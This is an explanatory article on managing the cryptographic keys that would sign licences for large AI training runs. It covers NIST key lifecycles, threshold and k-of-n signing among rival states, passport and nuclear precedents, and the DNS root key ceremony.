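# Key management for signed licences that authorise large AI training runs

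## What a signed training licence and a key lifecycle are

A signed training licence is a digital message that allows a named chip, cluster or training run to do a stated amount of computing. The idea comes from compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through the hardware used to train models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, running together for weeks or months, and only a handful of firms can make them. Several researchers have therefore proposed accelerators that stop or slow drastically unless they receive a current licence from a regulator or a group of states. A signatory is anyone who holds a key that can sign these licences. The signature depends on a secret number called the private key. Engineers use the term key management for the work of creating, guarding, replacing and eventually destroying that number, and the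 scheme can be no better than the care people take in this work.

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single step of arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they do 10^20 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Suppose also that five parties could sign the licences. Ordinary key management might not work for this cluster, because it was developed for owners who wanted it.

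### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder gives to anyone who needs it. Nobody should be able to compute the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time. A digital signature scheme consists of three procedures. Key generation produces a private key sk and a public key pk. Signing uses sk and a message m to produce a signature s = Sign(sk, m). Verification uses pk, m and s, and Verify(pk, m, s) returns yes or no. The scheme is secure if a person who knows pk and has seen any number of genuine signatures still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

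A chip that contains only pk can recognise a genuine licence but cannot make one, so opening the chip and reading pk does not help its owner forge a licence. The owner also cannot edit a real licence, because changing even one digit of the permitted number of FLOP makes verification fail. A signature alone does not prove that the approval is recent. To stop an owner from reusing an old licence, the chip can issue a nonce, a number it uses only once, for the signatory to include in the signed message.

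A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party, usually with a start date and an end date. In a licensing scheme, the chip would hold the public half of a long-lived root key. The root key's holder would use it rarely, mainly to sign a certificate for an issuing key, which has a shorter life and signs the everyday licences. The chip checks the certificate against the root public key and then checks the licence against the issuing key. Web browsers check a bank's website in much the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes cryptographic standards, notes that a root public key need not be secret, but that everything depends on its being authentic.

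Signatories would keep their private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without releasing it, so an official can request a signature but cannot copy the key. An intruder who takes control of the requests can still obtain signatures, so the rules about who may use the device matter as much as its tamper resistance.

Each accelerator would also need its own secret key, called the device key, to prove its identity. The chip can use this key to sign an attestation, which is a report of which chip it is, what software it runs and how much computing it has done.

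Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's own functions. Under secure boot, a chip starts by running a small program in permanent memory, which loads the firmware only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. A licence check in firmware needs this protection because an owner who could load altered firmware could leave the check out. Whoever signs the firmware, currently the chip maker, can therefore rewrite the rules that the licences are supposed to enforce. Much of this technology already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes Nvidia's H100 accelerator as having keys fused into it at manufacture, secure boot with signed firmware, and remote attestation.

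### The life of a key

The standard guide to managing keys is NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57). Revision 5 of Part 1 is the current final version. Barker and Barker (2025) released a draft of Revision 6 on 5 December 2025, which adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and a section on storing keys. Revision 6 is still a draft in the publication list in NIST's *Key Management*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026.

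NIST describes six states through which a key may pass. Applied to an issuing key, they look like this:

| State | Permitted use | What it would mean for an issuing key |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Only to prove that the holder has the key | The signatory has generated the key but not authorised it |
| Active | The private half signs, the public half verifies | The signatory is issuing licences |
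| Suspended | No signing; sometimes verification of earlier signatures | The signatory suspects a theft and is investigating |
| Deactivated | Verification of signatures made before the key's term ended | No new licences, though old ones may still run |
| Compromised | No signing; verification only under tight controls | An outsider has, or may have, the private half |
| Destroyed | None, though records may remain | The key no longer exists |

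The private and public keys in a signing pair can be in different states. When the term ends, the signatory must destroy the private key at once, while the public key moves to the deactivated state so that people can still check old signatures. If someone steals the private key, both keys become compromised at the same time. A suspended key can return to active use once the suspicion clears, so the holder doesn't have to replace it after a false alarm, but signatures made during the suspension are invalid. NIST wants a record of every change of state.

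NIST's rule for compromised keys is hard to apply to chips. It allows a person to verify an old signature whose key has been stolen if, for instance, a reliable timestamp places the signature before the theft, and only where the users understand the possible consequences. An accelerator can't understand those consequences, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will accept a licence signed the day before a theft and how it will verify the date.

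NIST groups the states into four phases, each with its own duties, and a key may never go back to an earlier phase. In the pre-operational phase, the organisation registers the parties, verifies their identities, and decides which algorithms and authorities the system will trust. It generates keys inside modules validated under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices, or gets them from another source that the US government has approved. A party that will sign messages should generate its own key pair, and if it does, it must not give the private key to any other party. Manufacturers that install keys in the factory must protect them during installation and must never let test keys go into service.

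In the operational phase, the holder uses the key, should log each use, and replaces the key when its term runs out. The post-operational phase involves archiving whatever people still need to process old messages, withdrawing trust from leaked keys, and destroying what nobody needs. NIST warns that erasing a key may mean overwriting it several times, and that a key held in memory for a long time can become "burned in". Once the key is destroyed, the holder may keep its name, type and history for auditors.

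The cryptoperiod is NIST's term for how long a key may stay in use. For signatures, NIST distinguishes the time during which the private key may sign from the usually longer time during which others may verify. A short cryptoperiod limits how much damage a stolen key can do and how long an attacker has to steal it. NIST adds that physical and procedural protection often matters more to the choice of cryptoperiod than the mathematics does, because breaking into a system usually takes less effort than breaking an approved algorithm. As rough orders of magnitude, NIST suggests one to three years for a private signing key, several years for the matching public key, and one to two years for a key that a device or person uses to prove identity.

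The issuing key fits these figures well. With a term of one to three years, it could cover between three and nine of the 116-day runs, back to back. The device key does not fit, because it is fused into silicon and lasts as long as the chip. In any accelerator that has been in service for more than two years, it has been used for longer than NIST suggests for that type of key. The root key has the same problem, since its public half is in every chip sold. NIST accepts that where changing keys would mean reaching a very large number of scattered holders, it may be better to pay for stronger protection and keep the keys longer. A licensing scheme would have to rely on that exception for its most valuable keys.

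### From export controls to a shared start switch

Two reports published in January 2024 described hardware licences in engineering terms, and both were written with export controls in mind. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne and colleagues, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. To address the smuggling of AI chips, which they expected to grow, the authors proposed a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre accelerator. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could decline to do so if the chip turned up in the wrong hands. The authors thought that the same equipment might later serve international agreements on large training runs.

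In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described a scheme called Offline Licensing. According to Ansari's summary, an accelerator whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance, and the RAND team compared this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers.

In both designs the usual issuer is one firm or one government. A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) listed multiparty control among its enforcement mechanisms, as a way to prevent risky training runs. As Ansari describes the mechanism, training would begin only when every required party had signed. Later proposals vary the approval rule, and one would accept a majority of a defined set of governments.

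The change is larger than the wording suggests, because an export licence lets the seller's government keep some control over chips that have left the country, while a shared start switch asks each state to accept that others may keep its chips idle. The switch also partly answers a worry raised by Sastry and colleagues, that control over computing could concentrate power, since no single keyholder could start a run alone. They did not present it as a settled recommendation, and they differed widely over which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

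### A check that restrains the owner

In most key management, the owner of a device wants its checks to work. Someone using a bank's website wants the browser to reject a forged certificate, and installs the update that removes a stolen key because the theft threatens their own money. Google also runs checks for its own benefit. CNAS notes that it uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised its own data-centre chips.

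A training licence uses the check to restrain the hardware's owner. The developer with 100,000 accelerators owns and houses them and supplies their power and network connection, but it may want to begin a run that the signatories have refused. Everything that ordinary practice leaves to the owner's self-interest now needs either another motive or hardware that enforces it. For example, a notice that a key has been stolen is useful only if it reaches the chip, and the owner can block it by cutting the network connection. The owner also has physical possession of the chips, and CNAS warns that the commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. It counts any company trying to evade the rules as an attacker, however respectable.

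Similar systems already exist. The iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, including ones its owner wants. Many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating, and Intel On Demand withholds features of a processor the customer already has. These systems work well enough for their makers, and they are evidence that a signature check can restrict what unwilling owners do across a great many devices. But in each case a company sets the rules for its own product, and a customer who bypasses the check gains an app, an easier game or some processing speed. A developer or state that bypasses a training licence gains a frontier model, and can afford to spend far more on the attempt.

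Sources disagree about how strong the hardware would then have to be. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evidence rather than absolute resistance to tampering, so that interference leaves traces for an inspector to find, as in the verification of nuclear materials. CNAS regards tamper-evidence as a promising next step where occasional inspections are possible, with full tamper-proofing to follow in later generations of chips. Either way, the cryptography depends on someone having the right to enter the building, which browser makers have never needed.

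The keyholders differ from the usual ones too. NIST permits an organisation to distribute a signing key among its employees and devices because it considers the organisation the key's owner and them its representatives. Five states that distrust one another have no organisation above them to own the key. They may also disagree on which HSMs to buy, because NIST's guidance relies on modules validated under an American standard. Ansari compares shared control of training to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, which helps explain the mechanism but is misleading about the people. Two launch officers serve under one command that can replace either of them, whereas rival signatories answer to different governments, and one of them may find it useful to refuse, delay or leave.

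Each day the example cluster waits for a signature, it loses 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 1% of the whole run. NIST cautions that changing keys too often can do more harm than good where loss of service is the main concern. NIST is referring to accidental loss, but a signatory to training licences could cause the same loss deliberately by not signing.

### The position in December 2026

Nobody has built a system in which several parties must sign before a training run begins. In an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari found no prototype and rated such control "speculative", the lowest of four grades, which is for ideas without a clear path to implementation. The open questions in that review include how to design the key management system, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari thinks engineers could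 build a system with a single licensing authority in the near term, using existing commercial security features, but a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research. CNAS estimated in 2024 that hardening the chips would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. Ansari, citing the same researchers, adds another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

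Confidence in the mathematics behind the signatures has also fallen. On 2 December 2026 three US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, concluded from the NSA's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many everyday signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified larger keys and the new list may simply repeat it.

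The disagreement matters for chip licensing because the most detailed circuit design that Ansari reviews checks licences with an elliptic-curve method and hardwires the public keys into permanent memory. If the curve in such a chip were broken, an outsider could work out the private key from the public one and sign licences at will, and the only full remedy would be new chips. Hurst advises building systems so that their operators can change algorithms again without an outage. That advice holds whichever reading is right, but fixed circuits make it hard to follow.

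The law does not yet require training licences either. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the example run's compute. These developers must, for example, assess risks and report serious incidents, but no official has to sign anything before training starts.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to prevent smuggling to China by requiring location verification for exported AI chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor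 industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text of the defence bill in December and quoted a clause of the committee's version that gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The act could lead to chips that prove their identity to a distant server, which a licensing scheme would also need, but it would not make the chips need anyone's permission to compute.

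Three broader bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as giving a new Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing in the ordinary sense, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before a company deployed them, even internally.

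None of the three, on this account, would require approval before training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let a federal body make companies set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which plainly include computing power. Developers could still begin any run within those limits without approval. The draft would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to order a halt almost immediately, though most of its other measures would wait 18 months. The Secretary would have to notice a dangerous project and act to stop it, whereas under a licensing scheme the 100,000 accelerators could not start the run until someone signed a licence.

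## Choosing who can sign

Whoever holds the signing key decides which training runs go ahead. A law or treaty may set out how to decide, but the chip checks only the signature. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) reach the same conclusion about AI agents already in service, and treat the holder of the licence-signing key as the real governing authority. In their scheme, the people an agent affects spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and a signed licence then releases the agent's computing power. They consider giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must act together. Whichever of these held the key could ignore the result of the spending and sign anyway, and the hardware would still run.

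For large training runs the candidates are the company that makes the chips, a national regulator, an international body and a group of states.

### A single keyholder

The chipmaker could start signing licences soonest. It already signs the firmware, runs servers that its customers use, and keeps a record of each chip's public key where its chips support attestation. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that chips with common security features could support licensing within a year, through a firmware update. But he thought chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. The chipmaker also has a financial conflict, since the applicants would be its own customers, and refusing them often would make its chips less useful to its biggest buyers.

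Petrie would have the regulator judge applications and sign licences with its own private key, while the chipmaker delivers them through its existing servers. This would spare the regulator most of the technical burden and prevent the chipmaker from approving a run by accident. However, the regulator's public key would be in firmware that the chipmaker signs, and Petrie lists a dishonest employee at the chipmaker among the risks. The chipmaker is therefore a signatory in practice, even if no treaty mentions it, unless the chip also requires the other signatories to approve its firmware.

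A national regulator has legal powers that a company lacks. It can ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, and it can send inspectors. It can stop licensing chips that turn out to be missing. Petrie imagines owners sending their chips' identity numbers through a website or by email. A single office can also order a halt in an emergency without negotiating with anyone.

Within one country this is probably the best arrangement, but other countries have good reason to resist it. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disabling as political, because whoever controls it gains a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. A developer abroad could lose the use of its cluster over a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Domestic users also face a risk. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled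 Guarantees* that a government which licenses each device separately gains much more power over individual users and could abuse it.

An international body could apply the same rules to every country's developers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chip manufacturers would rather meet one multilateral standard than several national ones, although it also raises the question of why the leading AI nations would accept verification in their chips at all. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all the major powers would trust with such authority.

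Aarne and Petrie's alternative, FlexHEG, puts the trusted third party in the hardware. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and check the chip's work against a set of rules. They still want an international body, but it would agree on a trusted design, oversee production and keep a registry of chips. The states themselves would sign the rules. This division seems wise, because thieves would have as much reason to target an international body with the only key as a national regulator, and the international body would have fewer police to protect it.

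If a group of states shares control, no single keyholder can compromise the whole system, but decisions take longer and require bargaining. Each member also has to know enough about a proposed run to judge it, while the developer will want to keep those details from its competitors, and its government may want to keep them from the other members. Ansari found that people had proposed spreading the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but that nobody had designed the arrangement in detail. Aarne and Petrie come closest, in an appendix on how states might approve changes to the rules. Their method relies on chips that can count signatures.

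### Counting signatures

Under k-of-n approval, a message is valid only if at least k of n signatories have signed it. Petrie suggested in 2024 that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of them, so that a thief with one key could not issue licences. With five regulators, a two-thirds rule would require four signatures.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for the check. They wrote it for firmware updates, but a chip could check a licence in the same way. The program takes in the update, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. First it computes a hash of the update, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Then it goes through the signatures one by one:

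1. If the signer's name is not in the table, it skips the signature.
2. If it has already counted a valid signature from that signer, it skips this one.
3. Otherwise it looks up the signer's public key and checks the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the count.
4. As soon as the count reaches k, it accepts the update.

If the list runs out first, it rejects the update. The second step prevents one state from meeting a threshold of three by sending three signatures.

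Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the table of signers or k. They also suggest different thresholds for different purposes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Changes to the table need the strictest threshold. If any three of five signatories could amend it, they could remove the other two, and any promise made to those two would be worth very little.

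The program counts separate signatures, each made with a different private key. A *threshold signature* is a single signature that several parties make together, and the chip needs only one public key to check it. Each party has a share of the matching private key, and any k of them can sign, but none of them holds the whole key.

The method depends on a fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For three-of-five approval, let

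f(z) = x + az + bz²

where x is the private key, a and b are random, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. The five signatories receive the values f(1) to f(5). Any three of them could work out x, which is f(0), by adding up their shares with suitable weights λ. The weights depend only on which three take part. Two signatories with only two shares learn nothing about x.

The three signatories can also sign without ever working out x. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer chooses a random number r and computes s = r + cx, where c depends on the message and on a public value derived from r. Because x is only multiplied by c, the work can be split up. Each participant i computes sᵢ = rᵢ + cλᵢf(i) from its own random number and its own share. The three results add up to a valid s, and nothing in the signature shows the chip that three parties were involved. Practical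 protocols also protect against a participant who cheats in choosing its random number.

Threshold signatures would simplify the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each checking licences independently. A threshold signature would let each block store one public key and verify one signature per licence, rather than the five keys and at least three signatures that separate signing would require. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method whose private key is harder to split among several holders than a Schnorr key, though protocols for doing so exist. The group could also admit or drop a member without changing the chips, because the holders can create new shares of the same private key. The old shares would still work together,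 though, so everyone would have to trust enough of the old holders to destroy theirs.

Separate signatures suit states that do not trust one another. Each state can generate its own key, buy its own equipment and sign when it is ready, and everyone can see afterwards who approved what. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is already hard to prove that a state did *not* sign something. Doing so would probably take evidence from every device that contains the state's key. With separate signatures, anyone can at least prove that a state did sign by producing its signature. An ordinary threshold signature would remove that proof too, because it does not reveal which members took part. Rival states will probably value a record of who signed more than the simpler circuit that a threshold signature allows. A threshold signature may be more useful inside one state, where it could divide the national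 key among several agencies.

### Five signatories in numbers

If each of n signatories acts independently with probability p, the probability that at least k of them act is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signatories from n. Suppose that each of five signatories responds to a request in time with probability 0.95, and that each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. Both figures are assumptions, but they make it possible to compare the thresholds.

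| Signatures needed | Chance that enough signatories respond | Yearly chance that thieves get enough keys | Refusals needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.99997% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 0.38% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.00008% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.0000003% | 1 |

Three-of-five does well on both counts. Requiring all five makes theft almost irrelevant, but nearly a quarter of requests would miss their deadline even if no government objected. Repeated approvals make this worse. If the 116-day run needed a new licence every month, it would need four, and the chance of getting all four on time would be 36% if all five signatories had to sign, compared with 99.5% under three-of-five.

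The theft figures cover a single year, but thieves can accumulate keys over time. If keys are not replaced for five years, each has a 9.6% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves get at least three rises to 0.76%, about a hundred times the one-year figure. Replacing keys therefore remains important even with a high threshold.

States are also rarely independent. Suppose three of the five are close allies who always respond together or not at all. Under three-of-five, the chance of getting a licence in time drops from 99.9% to 95%. The other two signatories' keys make no difference, because they can neither approve a run without the allies nor stop one that the allies want. If the allies also share a computer network, so that one break-in exposes all three keys, the yearly chance of a successful theft is 2%, more than 250 times the figure in the table. But when all five must sign,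 the alliance raises the chance of a timely response from 77% to 86%, because there are fewer separate decisions to wait for.

Even enemies can share a weakness if they buy the same equipment. Suppose all five states keep their keys in the same model of HSM, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a flaw in it exposes every key. That is about thirteen times the chance of three of the five keys being stolen independently. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring different suppliers. It could also require at least one of the three signatures to come from outside the largest alliance. Petrie and Aarne's program would need an extra condition to enforce that signature rule, and they expect that real approval rules may be more complex than a simple count.

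A figure of 0.95 is reasonable for an office that is sometimes slow or offline, but none of these probabilities describes a state that refuses on purpose, because a government that objects to a run will keep objecting. The last column of the table is the relevant one for deliberate refusals.

The chip also cannot distinguish a refusal from a delay. If it treated silence as consent after a deadline, the owner could discard every refusal before it reached the chip. The chip can therefore count only signatures in favour, and Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off switch is a licence that expires. To handle an unresponsive signatory, designers can choose a lower k or have the signatories approve a fallback in advance.

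### Unanimous rules and majority extensions

Aarne and Petrie's appendix is about approving rules that would apply to everyone, rather than approving individual runs. For example, a rule might bar chips from using more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model unless the model passes safety tests. The chips would then enforce the rule without anyone signing each run.

In the basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each version of the rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, and a chip locks itself if its owner has not installed a newer version by then. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

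With the five signatories above, all five would respond in time to 77% of proposed changes, and at least three would respond in time to 99.9% of proposed extensions, so a slow office could hold up new rules without stopping any chips. The expiry date is meant to stop owners from keeping the old rules whenever the new ones are stricter. Aarne and Petrie suggest a period of about one month for the first versions, so that bugs can be fixed quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable.

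Without the majority extension, any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature, because a 116-day run always crosses at least one three-month expiry date. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

A veto still carries some danger under the extension. The same approver could agree to extend the old rules and then block any change that would close the loophole, leaving itself the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make such agreements unacceptable to many important states.

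They nevertheless start from unanimity because it prevents any group of states from changing the rules to serve its own political aims without the others' agreement. The drawback is that the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules are, and the more approvers there are, the less worried that state is likely to be. More approvers also take longer to agree, while AI keeps changing. A small group is faster, but it gives smaller states little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states could act as one collective approver. That would give them a veto as a group, though each state would still have to persuade the rest of the group to use it.

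The main alternative is a vote in which a change passes with k of n votes. Larger states could have more votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might be influential enough to negotiate a vote of their own. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie put it at n − k, but then the others would still have the k votes they need.) With five states, one vote each and a threshold of three, no state has a veto. Three of them could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by a fourth, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, whatever the formal system. They also see a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, which could stop that state from gaining too much power. Governments might accept this if they did not know which of them would be outvoted.

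Extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five states agree on stricter rules, and some of them then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for use in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to block a legitimate extension. With five approvers, the number needed to cheat and the number needed to block always add up to six. At a threshold of three, cheating and blocking each take three states, while a threshold of four would let two states shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

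Aarne and Petrie suggest two other defences. Chips could attest which version they are running and block any return to an older one, although a state might move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to further research.

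Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. If AI could affect the survival of humanity, perhaps every major power should have to consent to its development. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research, so that a dispute did not also shut down the AI systems that hospitals or banks relied on. The chips running those systems could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of permissions that no approver could withdraw, which they compare to a bill of rights. With a good baseline, states might not need extensions, and losing a vote would be less serious. But a baseline would be technically difficult, since nobody could force owners to correct its mistakes. It would also not help the example cluster, because a baseline would have to exclude a run on 100,000 accelerators.

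The signatories could also limit what future rules may contain. A ban on rules that favour particular states would be hard to write in a form that a chip could check. A "ratchet", which allows rules only to become looser, is easier. In its simplest form, nobody makes owners install updates, so they install only the ones that give them more freedom. The signatories then cannot tighten the rules in response to new dangers, or make owners fix security flaws. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might make sense after a serious AI incident, if states began with very strict limits and added exceptions as they learned more.

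### A licence from any one state

For licences that control individual chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. Disabling someone's chips would then effectively require all of those states to agree, which is good protection against coercion. If four of the five signatories tried to force a developer's government into a trade agreement by cutting off the developer's chips, the fifth could keep them running.

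The same rule makes theft as easy as possible, because one stolen key unlocks every chip in every country. In the example, the chance of such a theft is 9.6% a year and about 40% over five years. Someone who wants to force a government to sign a licence also needs to succeed with only one, and can pick the one least able to resist.

Petrie (2025) proposes limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. If the 100,000 accelerators came from ten equal batches, a thief with one batch's key could unlock 10,000 of them, which would take 1,157 days to complete the 10^27 FLOP run. But the precaution fails if the thief can take all ten keys from the same building.

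The main objection to using this rule for training runs, more serious than theft, is that any of the five states could license its own developers even if the other four objected. The rule therefore cannot make rival powers hold back together, which is the purpose of a shared start switch. A one-of-five rule can still be useful against smugglers and terrorists, whom none of the five would want to license, and against a government outside the five that claims to have lost some of its chips.

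Three-of-five is a better choice for licences, as long as no single alliance holds three of the keys. A state cannot approve its own run alone, and it takes three refusals to block another state's. Four allied states could still shut down the fifth state's chips by refusing to sign, and any rule that prevents this has to let some smaller group approve a run. If two signatures were enough, a state would need only one ally to approve its own run. The signatories will have to decide whether they are more afraid of a reckless run or of being cut off, and a state far ahead in AI will probably answer differently from one that is behind.

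### Two precedents for keys held by states

States already rely on one another's signatures to check passports, even when they are not on good terms. Each electronic passport has a chip with data signed by the country that issued it. *ePassport Basics*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, describes how each state creates one signing authority as its national point of trust and uses each of that authority's certificates to issue documents for three to five years. A border computer checks the passport through a chain of certificates that ends at the issuing state's root certificate, and rejects any certificate on a list of withdrawn ones. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) calls this a sovereign framework with "no single root", since there is no world authority above the national ones.

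ICAO runs a directory that helps states exchange certificates. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a participating state first deposits its root certificate, which it must send by secure diplomatic means, such as a diplomatic pouch. The state may use email if the recipient confirms the certificate through another channel, for instance by checking it against a printed hash sent by diplomatic mail.

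Each state still decides for itself whom to trust. According to ICAO's *Validating CSCA Certificates*, a state must confirm a foreign root certificate through a separate channel, but the standard does not specify which one. A state that has exchanged certificates with others can sign and publish a "master list" of the certificates it trusts. Other states can then use the list instead of repeating the exchanges, according to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Master List*. No state has to publish a list or include any particular country. Most states combine direct exchanges with downloads from the directory, according to ICAO's *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates*.

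The signatories of training licences could exchange their public keys in much the same way. But states in the passport system never have to make a decision together. Each one signs for its own travellers, and every other state decides whether to admit them. If someone steals one country's key, border officers can distrust that country's passports and still accept the rest. An accelerator cannot make that judgement, and under a one-of-five rule, accelerators in every country would accept a licence signed with the stolen key. Designers could make each state's key work only on accelerators in its own territory, as a passport key works only for one country's passports. That would limit the damage from a theft, but each state would again be free to approve its own runs.

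Dual-key control of nuclear weapons is closer to a shared start switch. Two governments, typically one that supplies the warhead and an ally that hosts it, must both act before anyone can use the weapon. A related device, the permissive action link, locks the weapon itself until more than one authorised person has helped to unlock it. Like a licence check in a chip, it stops someone who has the hardware from using it without authorisation.

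A veto over a dual-key nuclear weapon is much less disruptive than a veto over training. On an ordinary day neither government wants to use the weapon, so it does no harm if an ally is slow to answer or would refuse. A training cluster loses computing time as soon as a signature is late. Dual-key partners are also allies, and the supplier can post its own guards beside the warhead, whereas the accelerators would stay in the developer's buildings.

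## Generating the keys and building them into chips

Once five signatories have agreed on a threshold, they must generate their keys in a way that convinces each of them that no outsider obtained a copy. Generating a private key is quick, because it is only a large random number, but convincing a suspicious observer that nobody kept a copy takes hours of careful procedure. The best-documented example of such a procedure is the one for the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. That key serves the same purpose as the root key in a licensing scheme: it certifies a working key, which Verisign uses to sign the top level of the directory from day to day.

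### A key ceremony

ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names, keeps the DNS root key in HSMs at two guarded sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Its affiliate IANA runs them. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), no employee can reach the key alone. An administrator runs each key ceremony but may not enter the ceremony room without an internal witness. The HSMs and the credentials that activate them are in separate safes, and different people know the two combinations. Within their safe, the credentials are in safe-deposit boxes with two locks each. The administrator has the key to one lock, and a crypto officer, a volunteer from the internet's technical community who works for neither ICANN nor Verisign, has the key to the other.

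Each site has seven crypto officers, and nobody may serve at both. An HSM works only with smart cards from three of the seven, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, and the organisers try to have at least four officers present in case one cannot take part. With the auditor and support staff, a normal ceremony needs at least thirteen people. Journalists and members of the public may watch.

To generate a new root key, the participants follow a script that IANA has written in advance:

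1. The administrator activates the first HSM, which generates the key pair.
2. The administrator announces the fingerprint of the new key, so that the witnesses can later compare it with the one IANA publishes.
3. The administrator exports the public key, and makes encrypted backups of the private key, two for each site.
4. The staff load a backup into every other HSM in the building.
5. Couriers take copies to the other site, where the staff load them, usually at the next ceremony. The couriers initial the sealed packages and are not supposed to travel together.

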